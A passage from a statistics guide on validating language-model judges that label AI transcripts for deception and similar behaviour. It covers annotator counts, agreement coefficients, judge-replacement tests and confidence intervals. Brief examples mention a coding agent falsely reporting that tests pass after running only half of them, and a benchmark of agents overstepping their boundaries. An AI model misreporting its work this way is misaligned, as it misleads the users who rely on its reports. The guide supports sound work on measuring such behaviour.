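|---|---|---|
| Social media comments (toxicity) | 2,500 labels, 1 per item | 1,000 labels, 120 per item |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 1,000 labels, 1 per item | 500 labels, 80 per item |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 2,500 labels, 2 per item | 1,000 labels, 140 per item |

The pattern for majority labels had exceptions. On one data set with twelve categories, 100 labels per item worked best. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that evaluators should favour more items to match the majority and more raters per item, often more than ten, to capture the range of opinion.

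Two features of the simulation limit how far the right-hand column applies to behavioural labels. A thousand labels at 120 per item cover only about eight items, which is enough when every item comes from the same simple distribution, but eight transcripts could not represent the situations in which a model might deceive someone. Each simulated model also produced as many responses per item as there were human ratings, so part of the benefit came from sampling the models more often, not from having more people. The left-hand column is the better guide for an evaluator who wants a deception rate, while the right-hand column is relevant to a claim such as "readers are divided over whether this is deceptive".

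Projects often compromise on how much human labelling they collect. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) used crowdsourced ratings to test descriptions of what individual neurons in a neural network respond to. With about $0.70 to spend per description and a price of $0.004 per rating, it had two people rate each of 90 inputs. In the search evaluation reported in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but people checked only the first one so that the evaluation could cover more topics. An annotator count alone would not show that the other citations went unchecked, so the record also needs to state which items were eligible for a human label.

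### What a majority vote discards

Suppose three people read each of 100 transcripts. All three flag 6 of them as deceptive, two of the three flag another 6, only one flags another 10, and nobody flags the other 78. By majority vote, the deception rate is 12%. It is 22% if one flag is enough and 6% if all three must flag the transcript. An evaluator who stores the three individual labels can calculate all three rates later, while storing only the majority label preserves just the 12% rate.

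The majority label also hides the difference between the six unanimous transcripts and the six with a split vote. A judge that clears a transcript all three annotators flagged has probably made a mistake, but one that clears a split transcript matches the label of an annotator who used the same rubric. Scoring against majority labels counts both equally as misses. With the individual labels, the evaluator can check whether the judge's errors fall mainly on transcripts where people also disagree, and can look for unusually strict or lenient annotators.

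With an even number of votes, the outcome also depends on how the evaluator breaks ties. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges tied on 13% of the 400 pairs, and those ties counted as wrong answers. Megahed and colleagues broke ties at random. Either rule is defensible, but the choice affects the panel's accuracy, so the record should include the tie-breaking rule along with the votes.

### Adjudication, expertise and sight of the judge's label

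Adjudication means settling disagreements between annotators, either by discussion or by asking another person to decide. In a common arrangement, two people read all 200 transcripts and a third reads only those on which they differ. If they differ on 30, the total is 430 labels, though a reader told only that there were "three annotators" might assume 600. The third person alone decides those 30, the hardest transcripts in the set, because the first two votes cancel out. The evaluator should therefore record who that person was and whether they saw the first two labels.

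Agreement figures need to be calculated from the labels annotators gave before adjudication. In SummEval, a set of article summaries that people rated from 1 to 5, the experts' agreement (kappa) was 0.41 after the first round and 0.71 after the second. The first figure is the better guide to how consistently people can apply the criteria on their own. The second also reflects any changes the experts made between rounds, and if annotators see one another's answers before revising their own, their final labels are no longer independent. Storing the labels from both rounds keeps both figures available.

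SummEval also illustrates why a count should separate annotators by expertise. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that alpha between the two groups was at most 0.25 for each of the four qualities rated. Agreement within each group was considerably higher. Reporting "eight annotators" would hide that the two groups applied different standards, and an average of all eight ratings would mostly reflect the crowd workers, who outnumber the experts. The same problem could arise with behavioural labels if software engineers and general readers both label transcripts for reward hacking.

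Finally, a person who sees the judge's label first is checking an answer, which is a different task from labelling the transcript. In the earlier calibration set, the judge was wrong on 14 of the 200 transcripts, an accuracy of 93%. Suppose the annotators had seen its labels and let half of those errors pass. The reference labels would then contain 7 of the judge's mistakes, and its measured accuracy would rise to 96.5% although the judge had not improved. Adding more annotators who also see the judge's label would not fix this, because they could all be drawn towards the same answer. Evaluators should count these labels separately from labels that people gave without seeing the judge's answer, and should estimate sensitivity and specificity only from the labels given without seeing it.

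## Which measure of agreement should be recorded?

An entry such as "agreement: 0.83" in a judge's record could come from any of four comparisons, and each supports a different claim.

| Who is compared | A high figure suggests | It leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Person with person | People apply the rubric consistently | Whether the rubric captures the behaviour |
| Judge with person | The judge reads transcripts as people do | Whether those people are right |
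| Judge with judge | Different models read the rubric alike | Whether they share the same errors |
| Judge with itself | The judge's labels are stable | Whether it repeats the same error |

Model judges can agree with one another much more than they agree with people. In *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark for grammar and translation in several languages, the scores of three model judges correlated with one another at about 0.83 on average, but the scores of individual judges and individual people correlated at only about 0.65. *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) reports the two kinds of agreement separately and treats agreement with human ratings as the main test.

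Agreement between people also shows how high a judge's agreement with people could reasonably be. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) found an average kappa of 0.801 between people and called a judge human-like if its average kappa with people was within one standard deviation of that.

Such comparisons only work if both figures are measured in the same way. Suppose three annotators and a judge each mislabel 10% of transcripts, with independent errors. Any two annotators agree on 82% of transcripts, and so do the judge and any one annotator. But the judge agrees with the annotators' majority label on 88%, because the vote removes some of their errors. An evaluator who compared 88% with 82% would wrongly conclude that the judge is more accurate than a single annotator.

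### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. If both flag *a* transcripts, only the first flags *b*, only the second flags *c* and neither flags *d*, then

raw agreement (Pₒ) = (a + d) / (a + b + c + d)

Some of this agreement would occur even if both raters flagged transcripts at random. Cohen's kappa and AC1, a later coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, both correct for this with the same formula:

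coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, which the two coefficients estimate differently. If the raters flag shares p₁ and p₂ of the transcripts, and π is the average of those shares, then

- for kappa, Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)
- for AC1, Pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

The difference matters most when a behaviour is rare. Each set below contains 200 transcripts, and the raters disagree on 12 of them.

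| | Rare behaviour | Common behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Both raters flag | 4 | 94 |
| Only the first flags | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second flags | 6 | 6 |
| Neither flags | 184 | 94 |
| **Raw agreement** | 94% | 94% |
| Chance agreement for kappa | 90.5% | 50% |
| Chance agreement for AC1 | 9.5% | 50% |
| **Kappa** | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| **AC1** | 0.93 | 0.88 |

In the rare set, each rater flags 5% of transcripts. Two people flagging 5% at random would agree 90.5% of the time, almost always because neither had flagged the transcript. The raters agree 94% of the time, 3.5 percentage points above chance out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is 3.5 / 9.5, or 0.37. AC1 uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement and comes out at 0.93.

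### Is the drop in kappa a defect?

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti described this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa as a paradox, and many evaluators now treat it as a fault in kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out of its main results because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) uses AC1 because some of its reviews include or exclude nearly every study, so a few mistakes would sharply lower kappa.

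The objection that kappa is unstable when a behaviour is rare has merit. If the raters in the rare set had flagged five transcripts in common instead of four, and each still flagged ten, kappa would be 0.47. With three, it would be 0.26. AC1 would stay between 0.92 and 0.95.

But AC1 is stable partly because leaving harmless transcripts unflagged raises it so much. Suppose a judge that never flags anything replaces the second rater in the rare set. It misses all ten transcripts the first rater flagged, yet raw agreement rises to 95% and AC1 to 0.95, while kappa falls to zero. Even two raters who each flagged 5% of transcripts at random would have an expected AC1 of about 0.90. A high AC1 for a rare behaviour is therefore no evidence that the raters can recognise it.

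*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms described on social media, reports a kappa of 0.000 on some tasks where one annotator gave every item the same label, and attributes the low value to the kappa paradox. Zero is a reasonable result, though, because an annotator who never varies the label has given no evidence that they can tell the categories apart.

Both coefficients also change when the judge doesn't. The judge from the first worked example, with a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 95%, shows how:

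| Share of transcripts that are deceptive | 50% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement with the reference label | 85% | 93% | 95% |
| Kappa | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| AC1 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Share of the judge's flags that are correct | 94% | 63% | 13% |

As deception becomes rarer, kappa and the share of flags that are correct both fall, while AC1 rises. Kappa's dependence on the rate of deception is useful for deciding how far to trust the labels in one particular set, but it is a defect if the evaluator wants to measure a fixed property of the judge. Sensitivity and specificity are better suited to that. If half the transcripts in the calibration set are deceptive, the evaluator will measure a kappa of 0.70, which is a poor guide to how far to trust the same judge's labels in use if only 1% of transcripts are deceptive.

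The four counts are the most useful thing to record, because a reader can calculate all of these figures from them. If there is only room for summary figures, kappa and raw agreement should appear together, and AC1 should not appear alone for a rare behaviour. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports another alternative, PABAK, alongside kappa and AC1. For yes-or-no labels, PABAK adds no information beyond raw agreement, because it is twice the raw agreement minus one (0.88 in both sets of 200).

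The counts would help readers interpret *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their boundaries. The kappa between its Gemini-3-Flash judge and human annotators was 0.85 for file reading, 0.37 for following instructions, −0.01 for damage to the system environment and −0.02 for exhausting resources. The paper attributes the negative values largely to the rarity of those violations. Rarity explains how raw agreement can be high despite a negative kappa, but a negative kappa also means that the judge and annotators flagged the same cases less often than chance would predict. For example, if each flagged two of 200 transcripts and never the same one, raw agreement would be 98% and kappa −0.01. With so few violations, readers can't tell from the data whether the judge can detect them. The average kappa of 0.30 across the four behaviours hides both this problem and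 the good result for file reading.

### More raters, missing labels and numeric scores

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language data, matches the coefficients to the kind of data they suit:

| Data | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters, unordered categories | Cohen's kappa or AC1 |
| Two raters, ordered scores | Weighted kappa |
| Three or more raters, the same number of labels on every item | Fleiss' kappa |
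| Any number of raters, some labels missing, categories or scores | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Two or more raters, numeric scores | Intraclass correlation |

Weighted kappa treats close ratings as partial agreement, so ratings of 6 and 7 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 10. AC1 also has a weighted version.

Fleiss' kappa is based on the average share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If three people label a transcript and split two to one, one of the three pairs agrees, so the share for that transcript is one third. The coefficient then corrects the average for the agreement expected by chance, based on how often the raters used each category overall.

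Krippendorff's alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It suits a pool of annotators who divided the transcripts among themselves, as long as some transcripts have at least two labels. James rates it as only moderately sensitive to unbalanced categories, but in the rare set above, alpha is 0.37, the same as kappa.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between transcripts, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It has several versions, and the record needs to name the one used. Some versions give the reliability of a single rater, while others give the reliability of the average of several raters. If a single rater's reliability is 0.50, the average of three such raters has a reliability of 0.75, so an unlabelled 0.75 could mean good raters or the average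 of mediocre ones. The versions also differ in whether the correlation is lower when one rater consistently gives higher scores than the others.

### Why correlation is not agreement

Evaluators often compare a judge's scores with human scores by correlation, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. Suppose a judge always scores a transcript exactly two points higher than a person does, and a score of 7 or more counts as deceptive:

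| Person's score | Judge's score | Transcripts | Person flags | Judge flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 3 to 6 | 150 | No | No |
| 5 or 6 | 7 or 8 | 30 | No | Yes |
| 7 or 8 | 9 or 10 | 20 | Yes | Yes |

The correlation between the person's scores and the judge's is 1.00, although the two never give the same score. The person flags 10% of the transcripts as deceptive and the judge flags 25%. Kappa between their flags is 0.50. An intraclass correlation for consistency, which *Through the Judge's Eyes* uses for agreement among models, would also be 1.00. An intraclass correlation for absolute agreement would be lower.

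A high correlation is enough when the scores only decide which transcripts a person should read first. It can't validate a rate, because it doesn't show whether the judge and people put the same transcripts above the threshold. This applies even to the correlation of 0.86 that Gupta and colleagues report for Bloom. *Judge's Verdict* first filters judges by correlation, then calculates kappa for those that pass.

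Agreement to within one point has a similar weakness. The judges in *M-GATE* gave the same score on a five-point scale 59% of the time and were within one point 92% of the time. If a rate depends on a threshold, a one-point difference can change the label, so the evaluator should also calculate agreement after applying the threshold.

### Intervals and cut-offs

An agreement coefficient is estimated from a sample, so it needs its own confidence interval. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% interval for kappa of 0.09 to 0.65 for the rare set above and 0.81 to 0.95 for the common set. Both sets have 200 transcripts, but either rater flagged only 16 in the rare set, and those 16 provide almost all the information about whether the raters see deception in the same places. The interval for AC1 in the rare set is much narrower, at 0.90 to 0.97, but it includes 0.95, the value for the judge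 that never flags anything.

Occasionally an agreement coefficient can't be calculated, so it has no confidence interval. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study in which two models labelled research papers, reports raw agreement, kappa and AC1 with intervals from 2,000 random resamples of the data. In one group, every paper had the same label by design, so chance agreement was 100% and calculating kappa would have meant dividing by zero. The study leaves kappa undefined for that group rather than recording a zero, which would have looked like a measured failure to agree, and reports the other two measures.

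Readers often interpret kappa using bands that Landis and Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". These bands are only a convention and don't reflect how serious a wrong label would be. James summarises several criticisms, including one from Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks and would compare agreement with the level reached when the labelling is replicated. Conventions also differ between coefficients. A value of 0.70 is "substantial" as a kappa, but medical and psychometric researchers often call an intraclass correlation strong only above 0.75.

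The bands are even less informative when the interval is wide or the coefficient is different. The interval of 0.09 to 0.65 runs from barely better than chance to "substantial". Agreement in the rare set would be below "moderate" by kappa but "almost perfect" by AC1.

Liu's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, reports a similar gap in real data. Two trained coders and an ensemble of four models scored 200 speeches from the British House of Commons. The two coders' weighted AC1 for how well speakers justified their positions was 0.78, which Liu calls substantial, but their weighted kappa was only 0.12. Liu had preregistered kappa as the main measure but switched to AC1 because most speeches received the same score, and the thesis discloses this change.

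Unbalanced scores probably don't fully explain the low kappa between the two coders, because the second coder and the ensemble reached a weighted kappa of 0.57 on the same quality and the same speeches. The two coders seem to have disagreed more than their AC1 of 0.78 suggests, and readers can see this only because Liu reports both coefficients.

### When people disagree

Low agreement between annotators may mean that the rubric is poor, or that careful readers can reasonably reach different conclusions. Both were true in Liu's study when coders scored whether speakers engaged with opposing arguments. The lead coder gave the top score to 47.5% of speeches and the second coder to 1%. The lead coder gave credit for any substantive engagement, including reframing the issue, while the second coder required an explicit reply to a named position. Both readings fit the rubric's wording, so Liu recommends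 a tighter definition, with worked examples from the disputed speeches.

A clearer rubric can settle this kind of disagreement by choosing one definition. Suppose a coding agent reports that "the tests pass" after running half of them. One annotator calls this deceptive because the user now believes something false. Another wants evidence that the agent knew the claim was misleading. Writing either reading into the rubric would raise agreement, but the two versions would produce different deception rates from the same transcripts. High agreement therefore doesn't show that a rubric measures the right thing. James makes the same point, noting that oversimplified guidelines can produce high agreement.

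Some disagreement remains even when the instructions are clear. James cites research that found large differences between countries in how people label English-language hate speech, and advises researchers to preserve the spread of labels on subjective tasks. For a disputed transcript, "three of five annotators called this deceptive" is a more accurate record than "deceptive" alone.

Individual labels help an evaluator find the cause of disagreement. If annotators agree better on fresh transcripts after the rubric is revised, the old wording was probably the cause. If one annotator disagrees with all the others, that person may need more training, or may have noticed something the others missed. A split that follows the annotators' backgrounds suggests a difference in perspective, which more training could hide without resolving.

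### Can a judge replace an annotator?

Agreement figures don't by themselves show whether a judge is good enough to replace a person, so researchers have designed statistical tests for this. Liu's is an equivalence test, which checks whether two quantities are close enough to treat as interchangeable. It starts from the difference

AC1 (ensemble with lead coder) − AC1 (second coder with lead coder)

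The ensemble passes if the whole 95% interval for this difference lies between −0.10 and +0.10. Liu set these limits in advance as the largest acceptable difference in either direction. A standard significance test would be unsuitable because it can miss a large difference when the sample is small.

| | Coders with each other | Ensemble with lead coder | Difference (95% interval) | Ensemble with second coder |
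|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.93 |
| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.76 |

The ensemble passes on all three qualities. For counterarguments, however, passing means only that the ensemble agrees with the lead coder as poorly as the second coder does, and Liu advises against relying on the ensemble alone for that quality. The result also depends on which coder is the reference. If the second coder had been the reference, the difference for counterarguments would have been +0.28, far outside the permitted range. The record of such a test should therefore identify the reference coder.

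Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, avoid dependence on one person by leaving out each annotator in turn. They recommend at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. For categories, the test works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, calculate how often the judge's label matches the remaining annotators' labels, and how often the left-out annotator's label does.
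2. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both shares.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance. The allowance reflects the cost of human labels and is 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
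4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it succeeds against at least half of them.

On nine of their ten data sets, at least one of the six models they tried passed with some form of prompt.

Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the test has a serious weakness when behaviours are rare. In one of their data sets, experts gave 89% of summaries the top score for consistency, and a judge that always gave the top score would have passed. Suppose three annotators all flag the same 5 of 100 transcripts for deception, and the judge flags none. The judge ties with each annotator on 95 transcripts and loses on 5, so the shares are 95% for the judge and 100% for the annotator. That gap is small enough for the judge to pass even with the strictest recommended allowance, 0.1.

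Calderon and colleagues offer a correction that gives each category equal total weight. With this correction, the judge's share in the example drops to 50%, and the judge fails. However, the 100 transcripts then provide only as much information as about 19 equally weighted ones, so an evaluator testing a judge on a rare behaviour would need to find many more examples of that behaviour.

The test is also limited to data in which the same annotators labelled many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to data in which different people labelled different items. The adapted test repeatedly draws a random sample of items with three human labels each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If alpha among people is 0.60, disagreement is 0.40, so alpha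 may fall by at most 0.04.

The judge that never flags anything would fail this test. In the example with three annotators, replacing one human label per transcript with the judge's would reduce alpha from 1.00 to 0.48. Alpha, like kappa, is sensitive to rare categories, which is an advantage here.

Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 data sets. With the default prompt, the models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and data set, or 95 with each model's best prompt. Results depended heavily on the task. No model passed on a data set about persuasion, where alpha among people was 0.31, or on one about loneliness, where it was 0.90. One set of images had independent correct labels, which allowed a check of the test. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average annotator, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate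 ones did.

Researchers disagree about whether a judge should fail for agreeing with people more than they agree with each other. Liu's test rejects such a judge because unusually high agreement may mean the judge has settled on a few safe scores. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) also tests for equivalence in both directions, and bases the permitted difference on how much people vary among themselves. Omar and colleagues' main test has only a lower limit, because a judge that raises agreement may be less noisy than a typical annotator. Agreement rose in 49 of their 71 passing cases.

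The choice should depend on the intended use. A lower limit makes sense for a deception rate based on one label per transcript. A two-sided test is better for showing how opinion divides, because a judge that always agrees with the majority would hide the division. Omar and colleagues found in simulations that a judge that followed the larger of two groups of annotators passed easily, so they suggest testing each group separately when its views matter.

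All these tests compare the judge with a particular group of people, so the record should include how well those people agreed with each other. In the same simulations, a judge that labelled at random began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using their test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. The naive rate from a judge that passes can still be biased, because even a person's false flags would inflate the measured rate of a rare behaviour.

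## What uncertainty should the interval cover, and how is it computed?

The interval of about 10% to 14% around the naive rate of 12% shows how much the rate might change if the evaluator drew another 1,000 transcripts in the same way. Its width depends slightly on the formula and much more on what counts as drawing transcripts in the same way.

Much current practice follows *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so a test score estimates the score across that population. He recommends reporting the number of questions and the standard error with every score.

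### What the 95% refers to

Four different figures can appear after the 12%. If each flagged transcript counts as 1 and each unflagged one as 0, they are:

| Figure | Value | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 32.5 points | How much single labels vary around their average |
| Standard error | 1.0 point | How much the rate would vary from one sample of 1,000 to the next |
| 95% confidence interval | about 10% to 14% | A range from a procedure that captures the underlying rate in about 95 of 100 samples |
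| 95% credible interval | about 10% to 14% | A range that contains the underlying rate with 95% probability, given the data and a prior |

The standard deviation is √(0.12 × 0.88). Dividing it by √1,000 gives the standard error, and the usual confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the rate. A larger sample shrinks the standard error but not the standard deviation.

"12% ± 1" and "12% ± 2" can describe the same data, the first with a standard error and the second with a confidence interval. Charts from some behavioural evaluations, including Bloom's, show standard deviations instead. According to a conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), authors should state which kind of error bar they show, how they calculated it and which sources of variation it captures.

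A credible interval requires a prior, which states how plausible each rate was before anyone saw the data. People can then say what they usually want to say, that the rate probably lies in the interval. A confidence interval doesn't strictly support that statement, because its 95% is how often intervals computed this way would contain the true rate over many samples. With 1,000 transcripts and a prior that treats all rates as equally plausible, the two intervals are almost identical. A strong prior could make them differ more, so a record of a credible interval has to include the prior.

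### Which formula?

The usual formula is called the normal approximation, because it assumes that rates from repeated samples would follow a bell curve:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed rate and n is the number of transcripts. The formula's weakness is that it estimates the error in p from p itself. If the judge flags nothing, p and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width.

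Wilson's method avoids this by testing each candidate rate in turn. It keeps every rate that would make the observed 12% unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors, and calculates the standard error from the candidate. With z = 1.96, the limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 120 flags in 1,000, this gives 10.1% to 14.2%. The interval is slightly lopsided, with more room above 12% than below.

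The exact method, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution and guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its interval is usually wider. A bootstrap draws 1,000 transcripts at random from the evaluator's 1,000, allowing duplicates, and recalculates the rate. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the resulting rates form the interval.

| Method | 120 flags in 1,000 | 2 flags in 100 | 0 flags in 100 |
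|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 10.0% to 14.0% | −0.7% to 4.7% | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 10.1% to 14.2% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.7% |
| Exact | 10.0% to 14.2% | 0.2% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |
| Bootstrap | 10.0% to 14.1% | 0% to 5.0% | 0% to 0% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally plausible | 10.1% to 14.2% | 0.6% to 7.0% | 0% to 3.6% |

In the first column, the choice hardly matters. In the other two, the normal approximation and the bootstrap fail.

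Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, used simulations to measure how often 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They drew 100 true rates, spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and simulated 200 data sets for each rate at each size of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap interval also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time. Wilson's method and the Bayesian interval stayed close to 95% at every size.

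The 2.5-point shortfall is an average over all rates, but behavioural evaluators usually measure rates near zero. If a judge would flag 2% of transcripts in the long run, about 13% of samples of 100 transcripts will contain no flags. For those samples, the normal approximation gives an interval of zero width, which misses the 2%. The normal approximation's coverage at that rate is about 87%, compared with 95% for Wilson's method.

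Bowyer and colleagues agree with Miller that the normal approximation works for tests with thousands of questions, but in their paper's title they advise against using it with fewer than "a few hundred datapoints". For a rare behaviour, the number of flags is a better guide to whether the approximation works than the number of transcripts. With 2 flags in 1,000 transcripts, the normal approximation still gives a lower limit below zero, while Wilson's interval is 0.05% to 0.7%.

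Some people favour the bootstrap because it works for almost any statistic, including ones with no simple formula. Miller considers it unnecessary for ordinary averages. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, after simulations in which they were too narrow in almost every setting. For a single rate, Arawjo recommends Wilson's method. It takes no extra work and performs well at every sample size, so evaluators have little reason to use anything else for a simple rate from independent transcripts.

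### When the judge flags nothing

If the true rate of flags is θ, the chance of seeing none in n independent transcripts is (1 − θ)ⁿ. With 100 transcripts, this chance falls to 5% when θ is about 3%, so zero flags in 100 are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The rule of three, 3/n, gives nearly the same limit when n is larger than about 30.

The upper limits of 3.6% and 3.7% in the table are higher than the 3% limit because they come from two-sided intervals, which allocate half of the 5% error to a lower limit. The 3% limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% is on the upper side. Both methods are valid, but the record needs to show which one was used.

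Reading more transcripts lowers the limit slowly. To claim a rate below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 independent transcripts with no flags. The limit also applies only to how often the judge would flag a transcript. If the judge misses a quarter of deceptive transcripts, a 3% limit on flags allows a deception rate of about 4%.

### Ten runs of the same scenario

The formulas so far assume 1,000 unrelated transcripts, but evaluators often produce them by running the model 10 times on each of 100 scenarios. A scenario that leads the model to lie in one run will probably do so in the next, so the labels of the two runs are correlated.

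The calculation is the same as for correlated raters. If the labels of two runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the rate grows by a factor of

1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7

The standard error grows by √3.7, from 1.03 to 1.98 points, and the interval widens from about 10% to 14% to about 8.1% to 15.9%. The 1,000 transcripts are worth about 270 independent ones. (Using 270 as n in Wilson's formula gives 8.6% to 16.4%.)

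An evaluator can do this without knowing the correlation. When every scenario has the same number of runs, they can calculate the share of runs flagged in each scenario and treat those shares as the data. In the example, the 100 shares have a standard deviation of 19.8 points, and dividing by √100 gives the same standard error of 1.98 points. Miller's formula for clustered standard errors extends this to groups of unequal size.

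More runs soon stop helping, as the interval for a rate of 12% shows:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Transcripts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | ± 6.4 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | ± 3.9 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | ± 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ± 2.0 points |

Real tests can show effects this large. Miller calculated clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, but only 1.10 on RACE-H, a reading test. Researchers have to calculate the ratio from the data because they can't predict it from the test's design.

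The groups may also be larger than a scenario. If the evaluator produced the 100 scenarios by varying 10 basic situations, the 10 situations are the independent units, and the interval should be wider still. With so few groups, even the clustered formula is unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the formula gave intervals that were too narrow for small samples, and only a Bayesian model that explicitly represented the groups had the right coverage.

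### These scenarios, or scenarios like these?

The wider interval is right for a claim about situations of this kind in general. An evaluator might instead want to know how the model behaves on these particular 100 scenarios, perhaps because a regulator has prescribed them. Then the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, so the interval needs to cover only the variation between runs. In the example, that interval is 10.3% to 13.7%.

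*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American standards institute NIST, bases its analysis on this distinction. NIST's announcement of the report, *New Report*, defines "benchmark accuracy" as performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" as performance on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

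The same 1,000 transcripts therefore yield three intervals:

| Treatment of the data | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| These 100 scenarios only | 10.3% to 13.7% |
| All 1,000 transcripts treated as independent | 10.0% to 14.0% |
| New scenarios of the same kind | 8.1% to 15.9% |

A standard function given a list of 1,000 labels returns the middle interval. That interval is too wide for the fixed scenarios and much too narrow for new ones. A claim such as "this model deceives users in 12% of conversations" covers more than the scenarios tested, so it needs the last interval.

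### Two models on the same scenarios

When two models face the same scenarios, the evaluator can compare them scenario by scenario. Some scenarios provoke deception in both models and others in neither, and this shared variation cancels out in the difference.

Suppose models A and B each complete the same 1,000 scenarios once. The judge flags A in 120 and B in 145:

| | B flagged | B not flagged |
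|---|---|---|
| **A flagged** | 80 | 40 |
| **A not flagged** | 65 | 815 |

The difference is 2.5 percentage points. An evaluator who ignores the pairing gets a standard error of √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.5 points, and an interval from −0.5 to 5.5 points. With the pairing, the formula is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' labels, here 0.55. The standard error drops to 1.0 point and the interval runs from 0.5 to 4.5 points, which excludes zero. Only the 105 scenarios on which the labels differ contribute to the difference, 65 in one direction and 40 in the other.

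Readers can't recover this result from the two separate intervals. Wilson's method gives 10.1% to 14.2% for A and 12.5% to 16.8% for B. These overlap, so a reader comparing them by eye would probably see no difference. To allow a paired comparison later, the evaluator has to store each label with its scenario's identifier. If each scenario has several runs, the calculation uses the difference between the two models' average labels in each scenario.

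*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing can reduce the smallest difference a comparison can detect. For two models that each solve about half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming test, that difference is about 11 points without pairing. Pairing reduces it to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Across many tests, Wang found that most of the noise in paired comparisons came from each model's answers to the same question varying between runs. Extra runs are therefore more useful for comparing two similar models than the table for a single rate suggests.

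With small samples, the paired formula has the same weakness as the normal approximation. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo found better coverage in the worst cases with a simpler formula by Bonett and Price, which adds one to each of the two counts of items on which the models differ. In the example, the Bonett and Price formula gives the same interval to one decimal place.

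Pairing removes only variation that the two models share. If the judge scores one model lower because of its style, pairing narrows the interval but leaves the difference biased.

### Sources of variation the interval may leave out

Repeating the whole evaluation could change more than the scenarios:

| Source | What would change on repetition | Covered by an interval over scenarios? |
|---|---|---|
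| Scenarios | The evaluator writes or draws different ones | Yes |
| Runs of the tested model | The model responds differently to the same scenario | Yes |
| Repeated judge calls | The same judge labels the same transcript differently | Yes, if each label comes from a separate call |
| Choice of judge | Another model assigns the labels | No |
| Judge's prompt | Another wording of the same rubric | No |
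| Calibration set | People label a different 200 transcripts | No |

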